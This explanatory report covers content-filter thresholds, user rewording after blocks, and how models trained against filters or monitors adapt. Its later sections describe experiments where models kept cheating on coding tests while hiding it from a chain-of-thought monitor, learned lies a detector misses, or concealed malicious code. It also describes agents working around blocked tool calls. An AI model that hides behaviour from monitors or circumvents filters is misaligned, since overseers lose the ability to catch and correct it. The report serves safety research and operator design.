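Checking a classifier's error rate on text about a particular group requires deliberately sampling such text. If 2% of the assistant's scenes have a Muslim character, a random sample of 3,000 scenes will include about 60 of them. Even if the classifier wrongly flags none of those 60, its true false positive rate on such scenes could still be nearly 5%.

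### Thresholds in new conditions

A threshold that works in testing can fail when the audience changes. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on English and gave it two thresholds. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review. The researchers chose these thresholds on 738 English examples to minimize human review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

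They then froze the thresholds and tested English, Tamil, and code-mixed versions of 3,017 posts. Code-mixed text combines the two languages in one sentence, as many bilingual people do online.

| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil–English mix | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

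About a quarter of the posts got a different decision in code-mixed form. For example, the system allowed a neutral English statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous group but flagged the code-mixed version. The filter allowed fewer hateful posts in code-mixed form, but it went slightly over its 10% limit on false flags and more than doubled the reviewers' work. In Tamil, it stayed within both limits only by sending nearly two-thirds of posts to a reviewer.

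The size of the effect depends on the classifier. Another, MetaHateBERT, flagged 2.9% of harmless posts in English and 43.6% of the code-mixed versions. The researchers generated these versions with a language-model pipeline and discarded about a quarter as faulty, so real code-mixed messages may give different figures.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and code-mixed versions got different decisions. On code-mixed posts, this cut the rate of false flags to 4.6% and the rate of hate allowed through to 0.3%, but raised the review rate to 35.5%. An operator would usually have only the version the user typed and would need to translate it first. Translation would add delay and errors that the study didn't measure.

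Giving the generator new material can also change a filter's error rates, even when the audience stays the same. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested Llama Guard 3 as an output filter on eight generators answering harmful requests. Its false positive rate was 7–9% when the generators had no web page to work from, 14–18% when the prompt included a relevant page, and 21–25% when the generator fetched the page with a tool. One possible reason is that even a cautious answer contains more dangerous-sounding detail after the model has read about the subject. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary requests, but the filter's old false positive rate may not hold after an operator gives the crime-fiction assistant a search tool.

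The operator should repeat the trial after changing the generator, the classifier or the threshold, adding a tool, or opening the product to a new country or age group. Replacing the classifier takes the most work when the system rewrites flagged answers. In that case, Hu and colleagues advise collecting the answers the new classifier flags, labelling them independently, re-optimising the rewriter's instructions and testing the whole system on separate examples.

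### Watching for changes after launch

Labelling random samples is too slow to serve as an alarm. Under the strict setting, checking 100 unflagged answers a day would find a harmful one about every 39 days. Daily monitoring has to use signals that don't require labels, such as the number of flags, the spread of scores, complaints about blocks, and error codes showing that a filter has failed and let answers through unchecked.

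If flags arrive independently, the loose setting's 549 flags a day will vary by about 23 from chance alone. A day with more than about 620 flags is worth checking, though one writer working on a violent chapter could cause it. A gradual rise over several weeks more likely means that something has changed.

To find out what has changed, the operator can keep a fixed set of texts and score them again every day. If their scores move, the vendor has changed the classifier. Such changes may be uncommon, since Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results, but OpenAI plans further upgrades. The operator can also send the generator a fixed set of several hundred requests and score the new answers. If those scores rise while the fixed texts score the same, the generator's answers have changed. If neither set's scores have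 moved, the most likely explanation is that users are sending different requests, perhaps because they have learned what the filter blocks.

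## How users change their behaviour in response to filters

Google's sample error for a blocked request ends with "Please modify your input and retry," and Microsoft tells operators to "modify the prompt and try again." Operators may show users a different message, but rewording is the obvious thing to try after any block. At the strict setting, 86% of the crime-fiction assistant's blocks are mistakes, so most writers who reword want a harmless scene, though the users behind the 14% of blocks that are correct get the same advice.

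### How retries change what a filter prevents

Suppose a filter blocks 80% of the messages that ask for a real poison recipe, so each wording passes with probability 0.2. If the results are independent, someone who tries up to five wordings gets past the filter with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If a filter has an 80% chance of blocking each attempt, 100 people who each try up to five times and stop when they succeed will send about 336 messages. The filter will block about 269 of them, which is still 80%, but about 67 of the 100 people will get a message through. The block rate per message therefore overstates the share of people the filter stops.

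Attempts by the same user are rarely independent. Suppose a quarter of users have requests that pass the filter 80% of the time in any wording, and the rest have requests that never pass. First attempts still succeed 20% of the time, but only 25% of users get through within five attempts. If each user's chance stays fixed and the average is 20%, the share who succeed within five attempts must lie between 20% and 67%. The share can exceed 67% if users learn from their failures. For example, if each user's chance rises by 10 percentage points with each attempt, from 20% to 60%, 93% get through.

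Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 story requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Resending a refused request unchanged avoided another refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. Among users who tried both, resending worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one, perhaps because the earlier refusal was still in the model's context. These refusals came from the models themselves, whose answers vary between attempts. An input filter normally gives identical text the same score, so a blocked message can get through only if the user changes it.

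Different messages can also be blocked for the same reason. *EnigmaForge* (2026) reports that when researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 reasoning puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts. An honest user with a similar task could reword it many times and still be blocked.

Software sometimes retries without involving the user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the programs that run agents, lists retrying up to five times as one option after a content-filter block. An operator who uses such a program should count these automatic retries as well as those made by users.

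### A model of people who adapt

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that considers how many books applicants have at home because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

In the model, the designer first publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. A person with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

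f(y) − c(x, y)

People gain 2 units of utility by going from rejection to acceptance, so they change their features only if they can reach acceptance by giving up less than 2. The designer wants the final decisions to be correct for people's original features.

The model predicts that if a filter's threshold is published, content will cluster just below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and writers will reword a text to pass the filter only if they have to lower its score by 0.2 or less. Everyone whose text scores at least 0.6 but less than 0.8 will reword it to score just under 0.6. The filter then stops only texts that originally scored 0.8 or more.

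The operator can compensate by publishing a threshold of 0.4. Everyone with an original score between 0.4 and 0.6 can get below 0.4 for less than 2, but nobody at 0.6 or above can, so the final decisions are the ones the operator wanted. However, the harmless writers between 0.4 and 0.6 now have to reword scenes that would have passed before. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) introduces the term "social burden" for the expected cost to deserving people of being classified correctly. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) emphasises that this cost can differ between people. For instance, a novelist working in a second language may find rewording harder.

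Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable, which means they have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Buying books fits this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the difference in price. For general cost functions, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a set of classifiers can be learnable from examples when people don't respond to them but unlearnable when they do, even with very simple costs.

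Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions about how hard it is to adapt were partly wrong. Spam suits the model because adapting is hard for spammers, since removing the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of the message.

That framework fits conversations with a language model less well. What a user loses by rewording a request depends on how much of the intended meaning the new wording drops, and this loss needn't be separable into a term for each text. Users of a finished product usually see neither the threshold nor their score, and learn only whether a message passed. They also have only indirect control over an output filter's decision, because the filter scores text that the language model writes. Content may therefore not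 cluster just below a threshold, and the log studies described here didn't check whether it does.

The model also assumes that every change is cosmetic, because the correct decision about a person depends only on their original features. But a novelist who is blocked and then asks for the confession without the recipe has made a safer request. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) extends the theory to real improvements like this. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) extends it to users who want the same outcome as the system's designer, as a wrongly blocked novelist does.

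### What people do after a refusal

Comparing users who were refused with users who weren't is misleading, because the two groups ask for different things. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness of language models, which sometimes refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. The data covered 15 models and came from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

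Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the published figures imply that about 14% of refused users wrote again, compared with about 28% who would have done so if the model had answered. People who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the model does, so the raw gap can greatly overstate the effect of a refusal. For the Koala model, adjusting for this reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

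Kireyev had a language model sort the next messages of users who did write again, leaving out empty ones:

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Pressures or tries to trick the model | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

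The figure in the first row is high after an answer because people often ask for changes to what they got. The clearest differences are in pressure, which was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints, which were eight times as common. Even so, an operator who relied on complaints to find false positives would hear from very few of the people affected.

User reactions may be a poor guide to how often a model refuses. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), about 2.5% of responses in the LMSYS data and under 1% in WildChat were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether users had reacted positively, negatively or not at all.

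Users who leave a conversation have not necessarily given up. Deshmukh and colleagues linked successive versions of the same story prompt and found that 94% of the edited versions were in a different conversation from the version before. Some of the users Kireyev counted as lost may therefore have tried again in a new chat. Others may have been content to stop. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a transcript often can't show whether someone left satisfied or gave up.

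Many repeated requests are not reactions to refusals. Among sensitive story prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an ordinary answer. Chains of edits were longer for sexually explicit stories than for others even when the model had refused nothing, possibly because the writers were more interested in those stories.

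Some people deliberately word requests so that a model or filter will miss what they are asking for. In 83% of the edit chains where Deshmukh and colleagues found such an attempt, the first attempt was in the opening prompt. These people mostly weren't reacting to a refusal of the story they were requesting, although they may have learned from refusals of earlier stories.

All this evidence concerns refusals in the text of a model's answer, and users may react differently to an error message from a filter. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from free research sites, which, Kireyev notes, attract enthusiasts and testers.

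### How people feel about being refused

Experiments can test how the wording of a refusal affects users, which is mostly impossible with logs. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for a request and then rate a prepared response, which produced 3,840 ratings. People liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. They liked flat refusals least, and refusals that gave a reason or suggested an alternative somewhat more. The best-liked refusal was "partial compliance", a general answer without usable detail. It lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

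Partial compliance, as the researchers define it, appears cooperative and contains no statement of refusal, so an honest user may never learn that something is missing. The ratings don't capture this drawback.

Explaining refusals seems to help only when they are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 responses that included no refusals, a few or many. Explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, not safety. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate, so satisfaction scores are a poor guide to how often a system should refuse.

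*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about mental-health conversations with models. Users said they felt insulted or watched when a model misread their intentions. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model told them to see a doctor. Both the users and the mental-health professionals in the study wanted the model to ask a clarifying question before refusing. That would help users who are misunderstood, but someone with bad intentions could lie, and the model couldn't check their answer.

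### Coded words and departures

Social media platforms were moderating posts automatically long before today's chatbots existed, and their users have developed coded vocabulary in response. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed people about which kinds of altered wording they had seen and used. Its examples included substitutes for ordinary words about being gay, so a coded word is not good evidence that a post is harmful.

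*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) argues that writers who use coded language must change their wording enough to avoid detection while keeping it clear enough for readers to understand. The need to stay understandable may be a weaker limit in a private chat, where no human audience has to follow the message. The platform research shows that large groups of people will change their vocabulary in response to a filter, but not how far a chatbot's users would go.

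There is less evidence on whether people move to services with weaker filters. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) mentions creators who start over or leave a platform after moderation, but doesn't measure how many. Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress. Those failures weren't safety blocks, and neither study followed people to another service.

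A filter can look better than it is when it drives users away. If the crime-fiction assistant wrongly blocks so many violent scenes that the thriller writers leave, false positives will fall because fewer people ask for such scenes. The remaining users would be those with milder stories and those determined enough to keep rewording their requests.

### Judging accounts and retraining filters

One response to retries is to check a user's whole history instead of one message. Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI for patterns of content and behaviour that suggest misuse, separately from its content filter, and leaves operators to decide what to do about users who misuse their products. Checking only the current conversation would miss most of the edited prompts in WildChat, so the check has to cover the whole account. This requires storing more of what people write, and it still misses anyone who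 opens a second account.

Suppose the assistant restricts an account after a certain number of flags in a month. The table compares a person seeking a recipe, whose attempts each pass with probability 0.2, with two honest writers for whom the filter wrongly flags 3% of requests:

| Flags before restriction | Recipe seeker gets through first | Honest writer with 20 requests restricted | Honest writer with 200 requests restricted |
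|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 12% | 98% |
| 3 | 49% | 2% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | under 0.1% | 72% |

A limit strict enough to stop most recipe seekers would also restrict nearly every honest writer who uses the product heavily. Counting flags as a share of requests would be fairer to these writers but would let people hide harmful requests among many harmless ones. Counting only flags for dangerous instructions, and having a person check before restricting anyone, would better protect thriller writers.

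An operator can also retrain the classifier as users' language changes. This requires fresh labels, and it can produce new false positives if the classifier learns to treat a coded word as a sign of harm when harmless users have adopted it too. Operators who rent a filter depend on the vendor to retrain it. Microsoft doesn't use customers' prompts or answers to improve its filter without consent, so its filter may not learn the new vocabulary in an operator's product. Users can then adapt again to a retrained filter. Strategic classification was meant to avoid this cycle by anticipating users' responses, but according to *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), its algorithms were not yet in widespread use.

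### How much to explain

Operators have to decide whether a block message should give no reason, name the category, point to the passage or show the score. Google returns separate error codes for general safety blocks and for inputs blocked as jailbreaks, as prohibited content or because of a blocklist, so operators can write a different message for each. In Google AI Studio, a web tool for developers, users can hover over a blocked request to see the category and the probability of harm.

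A novelist who is told that a scene was blocked for "dangerous instructions" can remove the recipe and keep the character's confession. Someone who wants the recipe can learn from the same explanation what triggered the filter. Showing the score would help that person most, because they could see whether each change brought the message closer to passing, even while it was still blocked.

Withholding the reason for a refusal gives limited protection. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Secrecy also disadvantages honest users. In Kireyev's data for GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6, although the margins of error overlap.

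An explanation for a block also has to be true. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* treats naming the real reason as an unsolved problem. In the developers' own software, one route reported a refusal as an empty response and then sent the request again. If a classifier returns only a category and a score, any more specific reason in the message would be another model's guess.

The value of explaining depends on what share of the blocks are wrong. Suppose everyone whose answer the crime-fiction assistant blocks tries twice more. After a vague message, each attempt passes with probability 0.2. A clear message raises this to 0.6 for honest users, who can change the passage without losing anything they need, and to 0.3 for dishonest ones, who have to keep the harmful part. The daily results would be:

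| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers blocked at first | 2,985 | 199 |
| Harmful answers blocked at first | 475 | 350 |
| Extra harmless answers due to explaining | 1,433 | 96 |
| Extra harmful answers due to explaining | 71 | 53 |
| Harmless answers gained for each harmful one | about 20 | about 2 |

For an operator who considers a harmful answer 20 times as bad as a lost harmless one, explaining blocks would do as much good as harm at the strict setting, but messages should stay vague at the loose one. Operators can make the same comparison for each category. Clear messages make sense for gore and insults, and vaguer ones for dangerous instructions.

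Writers wrongly blocked in that last category need another way to get their scenes, such as an appeal to a human reviewer. An appeal lets the novelist explain the scene without the operator revealing what triggered the filter. If users appealed a tenth of the strict setting's 3,460 daily blocks, reviewers spending two minutes on each would need about 11.5 hours a day. Their decisions would also give the operator labelled false positives, but only from writers willing to wait and let a stranger read an unfinished chapter.

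## How models change when they are trained or prompted against a filter

Users respond to a filter by rewording their requests. A language model's answers can shift too, because providers and operators often train models on a filter's verdicts, sometimes without meaning to. A business that fine-tunes the crime-fiction assistant on last month's best conversations trains it only on answers that passed the filter, since users never saw the others.

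### How a verdict gets back to the model

A filter that only blocks answers doesn't change the model that generates them. Google writes in its guide for Google Cloud that its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". When a filter blocks an answer, it deletes the text and gives the model no feedback, so the next request goes to the same model. Filtering affects the model only if someone builds a loop that feeds the filter's verdicts back to it.

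A model can be trained against a filter through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The filter's score or verdict can be part of the reward. Fine-tuning on answers that passed the filter is gentler, because flagged answers are left out of the training data rather than penalised. Both methods change the model's weights and so affect every later user.

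An agent can also adapt without training if its software adds the error message to the conversation and lets the agent try again. This adaptation ends with the session unless someone later trains on the logs.

### What happens when only passing answers survive

Suppose 99% of the assistant's harmful answers are recipes in plain steps, which the filter catches 90% of the time, and 1% are recipes told in hints, which it catches 40% of the time. The operator fine-tunes the model on the answers that passed, and then does the same with the new model's answers. A plain recipe passes with probability 0.1 and a hinted one with probability 0.6, so each round multiplies the odds of a hinted recipe against a plain one by 6:

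odds after n rounds = (1/99) × 6ⁿ

If the filter also wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, as the strict setting does, the model changes like this:

| Rounds of training | Hinted recipes, as a share of harmful drafts | Harmful drafts per 100,000 | Harmful drafts the filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 500 | 89.5% |
| 1 | 6% | 54 | 87% |
| 2 | 27% | 7 | 77% |
| 3 | 69% | 2 | 56% |

A model can change in this way without intending to evade the filter or even representing it, because the selection happens in the training data.

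Harmful drafts have almost disappeared, which is a large gain for the operator, but the filter is now worse at catching the few that remain. A test on harmful answers collected before the training would not reveal this, because the filter would still catch 89.5% of them. If a new kind of request brings the harmful drafts back, the filter may miss nearly half of them.

The calculation assumes that each new model reproduces the mix of answers that passed the filter, that each round uses only the latest model's answers, and that the filter never changes. Real fine-tuning does not reproduce that mix exactly. A model that learns not to write plain recipes may also write fewer hinted ones, which would slow the shift. Or it may learn that hints are the right style for a poisoning scene, which would speed up the shift.

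Mixing in other data changes the result but doesn't always help. If half of each round's data came from the original model's unfiltered answers, hinted recipes would stay at about 1.4% of harmful drafts, but the model would still write about 265 harmful drafts per 100,000. Adding harmless answers that people have checked would make both kinds of recipe rarer without changing the ratio between them.

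Harm can even grow if the operator keeps only the answers that passed the filter and that users liked. Suppose the filter passes 60% of hinted recipes and 97% of harmless replies, and that among users who want a real recipe, 90% like a hinted recipe and 50% like a harmless reply. The operator then keeps a hinted recipe with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a harmless reply with probability 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485. On those users' requests, hinted recipes become about 11% more common relative to harmless replies in each round.

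The filter's false positives also shape the model. Suppose 10% of the harmless scenes are violent, and the filter wrongly flags 30% of those and no other harmless scenes. After three rounds, violent scenes would make up 3.7% of the harmless ones. The filter would block fewer scenes, which the operator might see as an improvement, but the model would have become worse at writing thrillers.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the general theory. They study models retrained on outputs that people picked from several candidates, as users of image generators do when they choose one picture out of four. With many candidates, each round changes the probability of an output according to

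new probability = old probability × e^reward / average of e^reward

where the reward measures how much people like that output. Replacing e^reward with the probability of passing the filter gives the calculation for the recipes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated rounds raise the average reward until only the outputs with the highest reward remain. For a filter, those are the texts it is least likely to flag, which would include any harmful kind that it never catches. In their experiments on small images, selecting by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

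*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining on verifier-filtered data in linear regression. The estimates converge on the truth if the verifier is unbiased, but with a slightly biased verifier they can improve at first and then level off or get worse, because each round adds more of the verifier's errors and leaves less of the original data. An operator who evaluates the model after one round may therefore see only the benefits.

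One round of training on filtered answers can work well. For ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues told reasoning models to refuse harmful prompts, kept the answers that Llama Guard 3 accepted, and fine-tuned the models on these and on accepted answers to harmless prompts. The smallest Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68% to 40% on one benchmark and from 66% to 34% on another, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%. The instruction to refuse probably explains part of this success, because it left the guard with mostly failed refusals to remove. Lee and colleagues generated the data only once, so we can't tell from their results what further rounds would do.

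### Why answers may gather at the threshold

Rewarding a model for passing a filter gives it a different incentive from rewarding it for being harmless. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the filter scores it below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the score from 0.6 to 0.49 earns the full reward, and lowering it further earns nothing more. Training methods also usually penalise large departures from the original model, which favours the smallest change that works. Ball and Haupt argue that training a model to avoid its filter therefore tends to push answers towards the threshold, much as strategic users would reword a text until it only just passes.

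According to a theorem about thresholds, an answer does worst when its score is right at the threshold. This holds if a higher score never makes passing the answer better or blocking it worse, and if the threshold is set where passing and blocking are equally good.

No answer can leave the system worse off than one that scores exactly at the threshold, where passing and blocking are equally good. This is because passing an answer that scores below the threshold is at least as good as passing one at it, and blocking an answer that scores above the threshold is at least as good as blocking one at it.

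The assumption about higher scores is reasonable if a higher score always means a higher probability of harm. It fails when the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of text, because an answer far below the threshold may then be more dangerous than one near it. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their training could produce more such answers.

A training method that moves answers away from a score of 0.5 assumes that the operator's threshold is about 0.5. If an operator considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false positive, the ideal threshold on a calibrated score is 0.048, so the worst answers for that operator score about 0.05. The training method would treat those answers as nearly perfect.

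### Training away from the threshold

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

reward = usefulness + |score − 0.5|

An answer that scores 0.5 gets nothing from the second term, and one that scores 0.1 or 0.9 gets 0.4. A separate reward model computes the usefulness term. Ball and Haupt trained four generators with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged the whole system's output, rating harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

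They also trained the generators on each half of the reward alone, and with a "prompt-aware" reward described below. These are the harmfulness ratings:

| Generator | Untrained | Boundary Guidance | Distance from 0.5 alone | Usefulness alone | Prompt-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
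| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Boundary Guidance reduced judged harmfulness in all four models. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose slightly for the 0.5B model and Gemma and didn't clearly change for the other two. On openly harmful prompts, however, the three larger models became less helpful.

The improvement doesn't clearly come from avoiding the threshold, however. For the 7B and 14B models, training on usefulness alone reduced harmfulness about as much. Only Gemma's results are good evidence that the distance term helps, since training on usefulness alone raised its harmfulness. The untrained models also gave few answers near the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, 87% of the 7B model's answers already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, and training raised this to 97%.

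The experiment also does not test the main argument, because it includes no model trained only to avoid flags. The results therefore do not show whether that kind of training would have pushed answers towards 0.5.

Training on distance alone gave low harmfulness for every model, but the smallest one did so by refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Training with weaker classifiers also reduced helpfulness. With the small ShieldGemma as the filter, the 7B model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With a Granite classifier of only 125 million parameters, harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71. A filter that is good enough for blocking may therefore not be good enough for training.

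Some of the other checks were less favourable. With PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the 7B model's scores barely changed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the models trained on distance alone, harmfulness still fell for all four, but helpfulness fell for the three smaller ones and rose for the 14B model. Adding long prompts to the training data made the 7B model more helpful, but its harmfulness fell slightly less. Ball and Haupt ran each training setup once and cut answers off after 96 tokens, which is too short for most scenes a novelist would request.

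### A reward for obvious harm

The distance term is symmetrical, so it rewards an answer that scores 0.95 as much as one that scores 0.05. A generator asked for a poison recipe can do equally well on this term by refusing plainly or complying blatantly. Ball and Haupt intend this, because the filter can easily block a blatant answer. The usefulness term may favour one over the other.

The generator could therefore become more dangerous on its own while the whole system becomes safer. This is an inference. The researchers didn't measure it, and their ratings couldn't reveal it because they count every blocked answer as harmless.

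Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would make little difference, since an answer scoring 0.95 would still be blocked. But if an operator switched to annotate mode, or if the filter failed open, users would receive answers that training had made more explicit. A replacement classifier might also miss some of these answers.

The prompt-aware reward encouraged high harm scores when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe, and low ones otherwise. After the 14B model was trained with this reward, the filter blocked 305 of its answers, up from 33, and the judged harmfulness of the whole system nearly doubled. The model complied more often, and the filter didn't catch every harmful answer. Ball and Haupt's main method pushes the model in the same direction, but less strongly. They report the number of blocked answers only for the prompt-aware version.

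### When training against a monitor teaches concealment

A model can also learn to keep the behaviour a classifier is meant to detect and change only the signs of it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, describes how they trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor looked for plans to cheat, such as making the tests pass without writing the required program. After training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious.

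The monitor in that experiment couldn't see the model's actions. The essay reports Josh Levy's objection that this made hiding the plan the easiest way to earn the reward. If the monitor had also read the code, solving the task honestly might have been easier. A moderation filter that scores only the final answer can similarly miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as in a tool call.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when such training produces honesty and when it produces evasion. Their lie detector used a language model's internal activations. They simulated raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, so an undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained models on the resulting preferences.

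If the detector catches a share q of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

on average. With a detector that catches 60%, that is 0.2, so telling the truth is much better than lying at random. Lying pays only for a model that has learned which lies the detector misses. Some models did learn this: under a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, they gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time.

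Other models became honest under the same incentives. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, evasion appeared when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and honesty when it caught more than about 80%. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also led to honesty. DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, did too, keeping deception below 25% with realistic detectors. A model trained with DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, so it has less chance to discover what the detector misses.

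The threshold partly determines whether a model trained against a lie detector learns honesty or evasion. Cundy and Gleave could make the same detector catch anywhere from 35% to 99.8% of lies by varying its false positive rate between 0 and 25%. A developer who raises the threshold to save on reviewing false alarms might therefore train the model to evade the detector when a lower threshold would have made it honest.

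Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. They also tried penalising every flagged answer without human review, which is closest to using a moderation filter as a reward. This worked about as well as the version with review when the detector was very sensitive, but gave erratic results with weaker detectors.

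Even so, 14% is high for a detector that caught 99% of the lies it was tested on. Training had made the remaining lies more likely to be ones the detector missed, as with the hinted recipes. And when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on one kind of data and used it on another, it flagged too many truthful answers to be practical. A provider could have the same problem if it trained its filter on short chat messages and then used it to train a model to write novels.

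These experiments deliberately rewarded undetected lies, so they provide little evidence of how often concealment would arise in ordinary safety training. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose work the essay also discusses, predict that the danger of concealment depends on whether the reward for the answer conflicts with the reward for what the monitor reads. A model rewarded for complete answers and penalized for flags faces this conflict whenever a complete answer would be harmful. A request to describe the moors creates no conflict because the best answer is also safe.

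Using more than one monitor may help. In an Anthropic experiment described in the essay, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide malicious code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler attacks when the monitor had access only to the code. If the monitor also had access to the reasoning, the model used that reasoning to argue that the code was innocent. Its reasoning no longer helped it succeed when the researchers trained it against both monitors at once. The result is promising for systems that combine several kinds of filter, though it comes from one model and one task.

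### Agents that see the block

An agent's behaviour can change within minutes, because everything it reads affects what it writes next. Suppose the crime-fiction assistant tries to publish the chapter with the recipe, and a filter on the tool call blocks it. If the software adds the error message to the conversation, the agent's next attempt takes it into account. The agent might remove the recipe, ask the novelist what to do, reword the passage, or publish the chapter through another tool that has no filter.

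The wording of the message can push the agent towards one of these. Messages written for people often include a request to modify the input and try again, which an agent may treat as an instruction. A better message for an agent would name the prohibited action and include an instruction to stop and ask the user. The operator's software often determines what the agent reads.

An agent can also make many attempts quickly. If each rewording has a 20% chance of success, as it did for the human recipe seekers, an agent that tries twenty times succeeds about 99% of the time. Operators should therefore limit blocked attempts per task rather than per message, with a single limit covering all the agent's tools and any copies of itself that share the work.

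How often real agents work around moderation filters is uncertain. The training experiments don't show this, because the models in them received a reward and never saw an error message. An operator can measure it by logging what an agent does after each block and having people sort a sample into corrected content, abandoned tasks and workarounds. If the operator later fine-tunes the agent on its successful tasks, they should exclude workarounds, because training on them may make a habit that lasted one session permanent.

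### Keeping a classifier out of training

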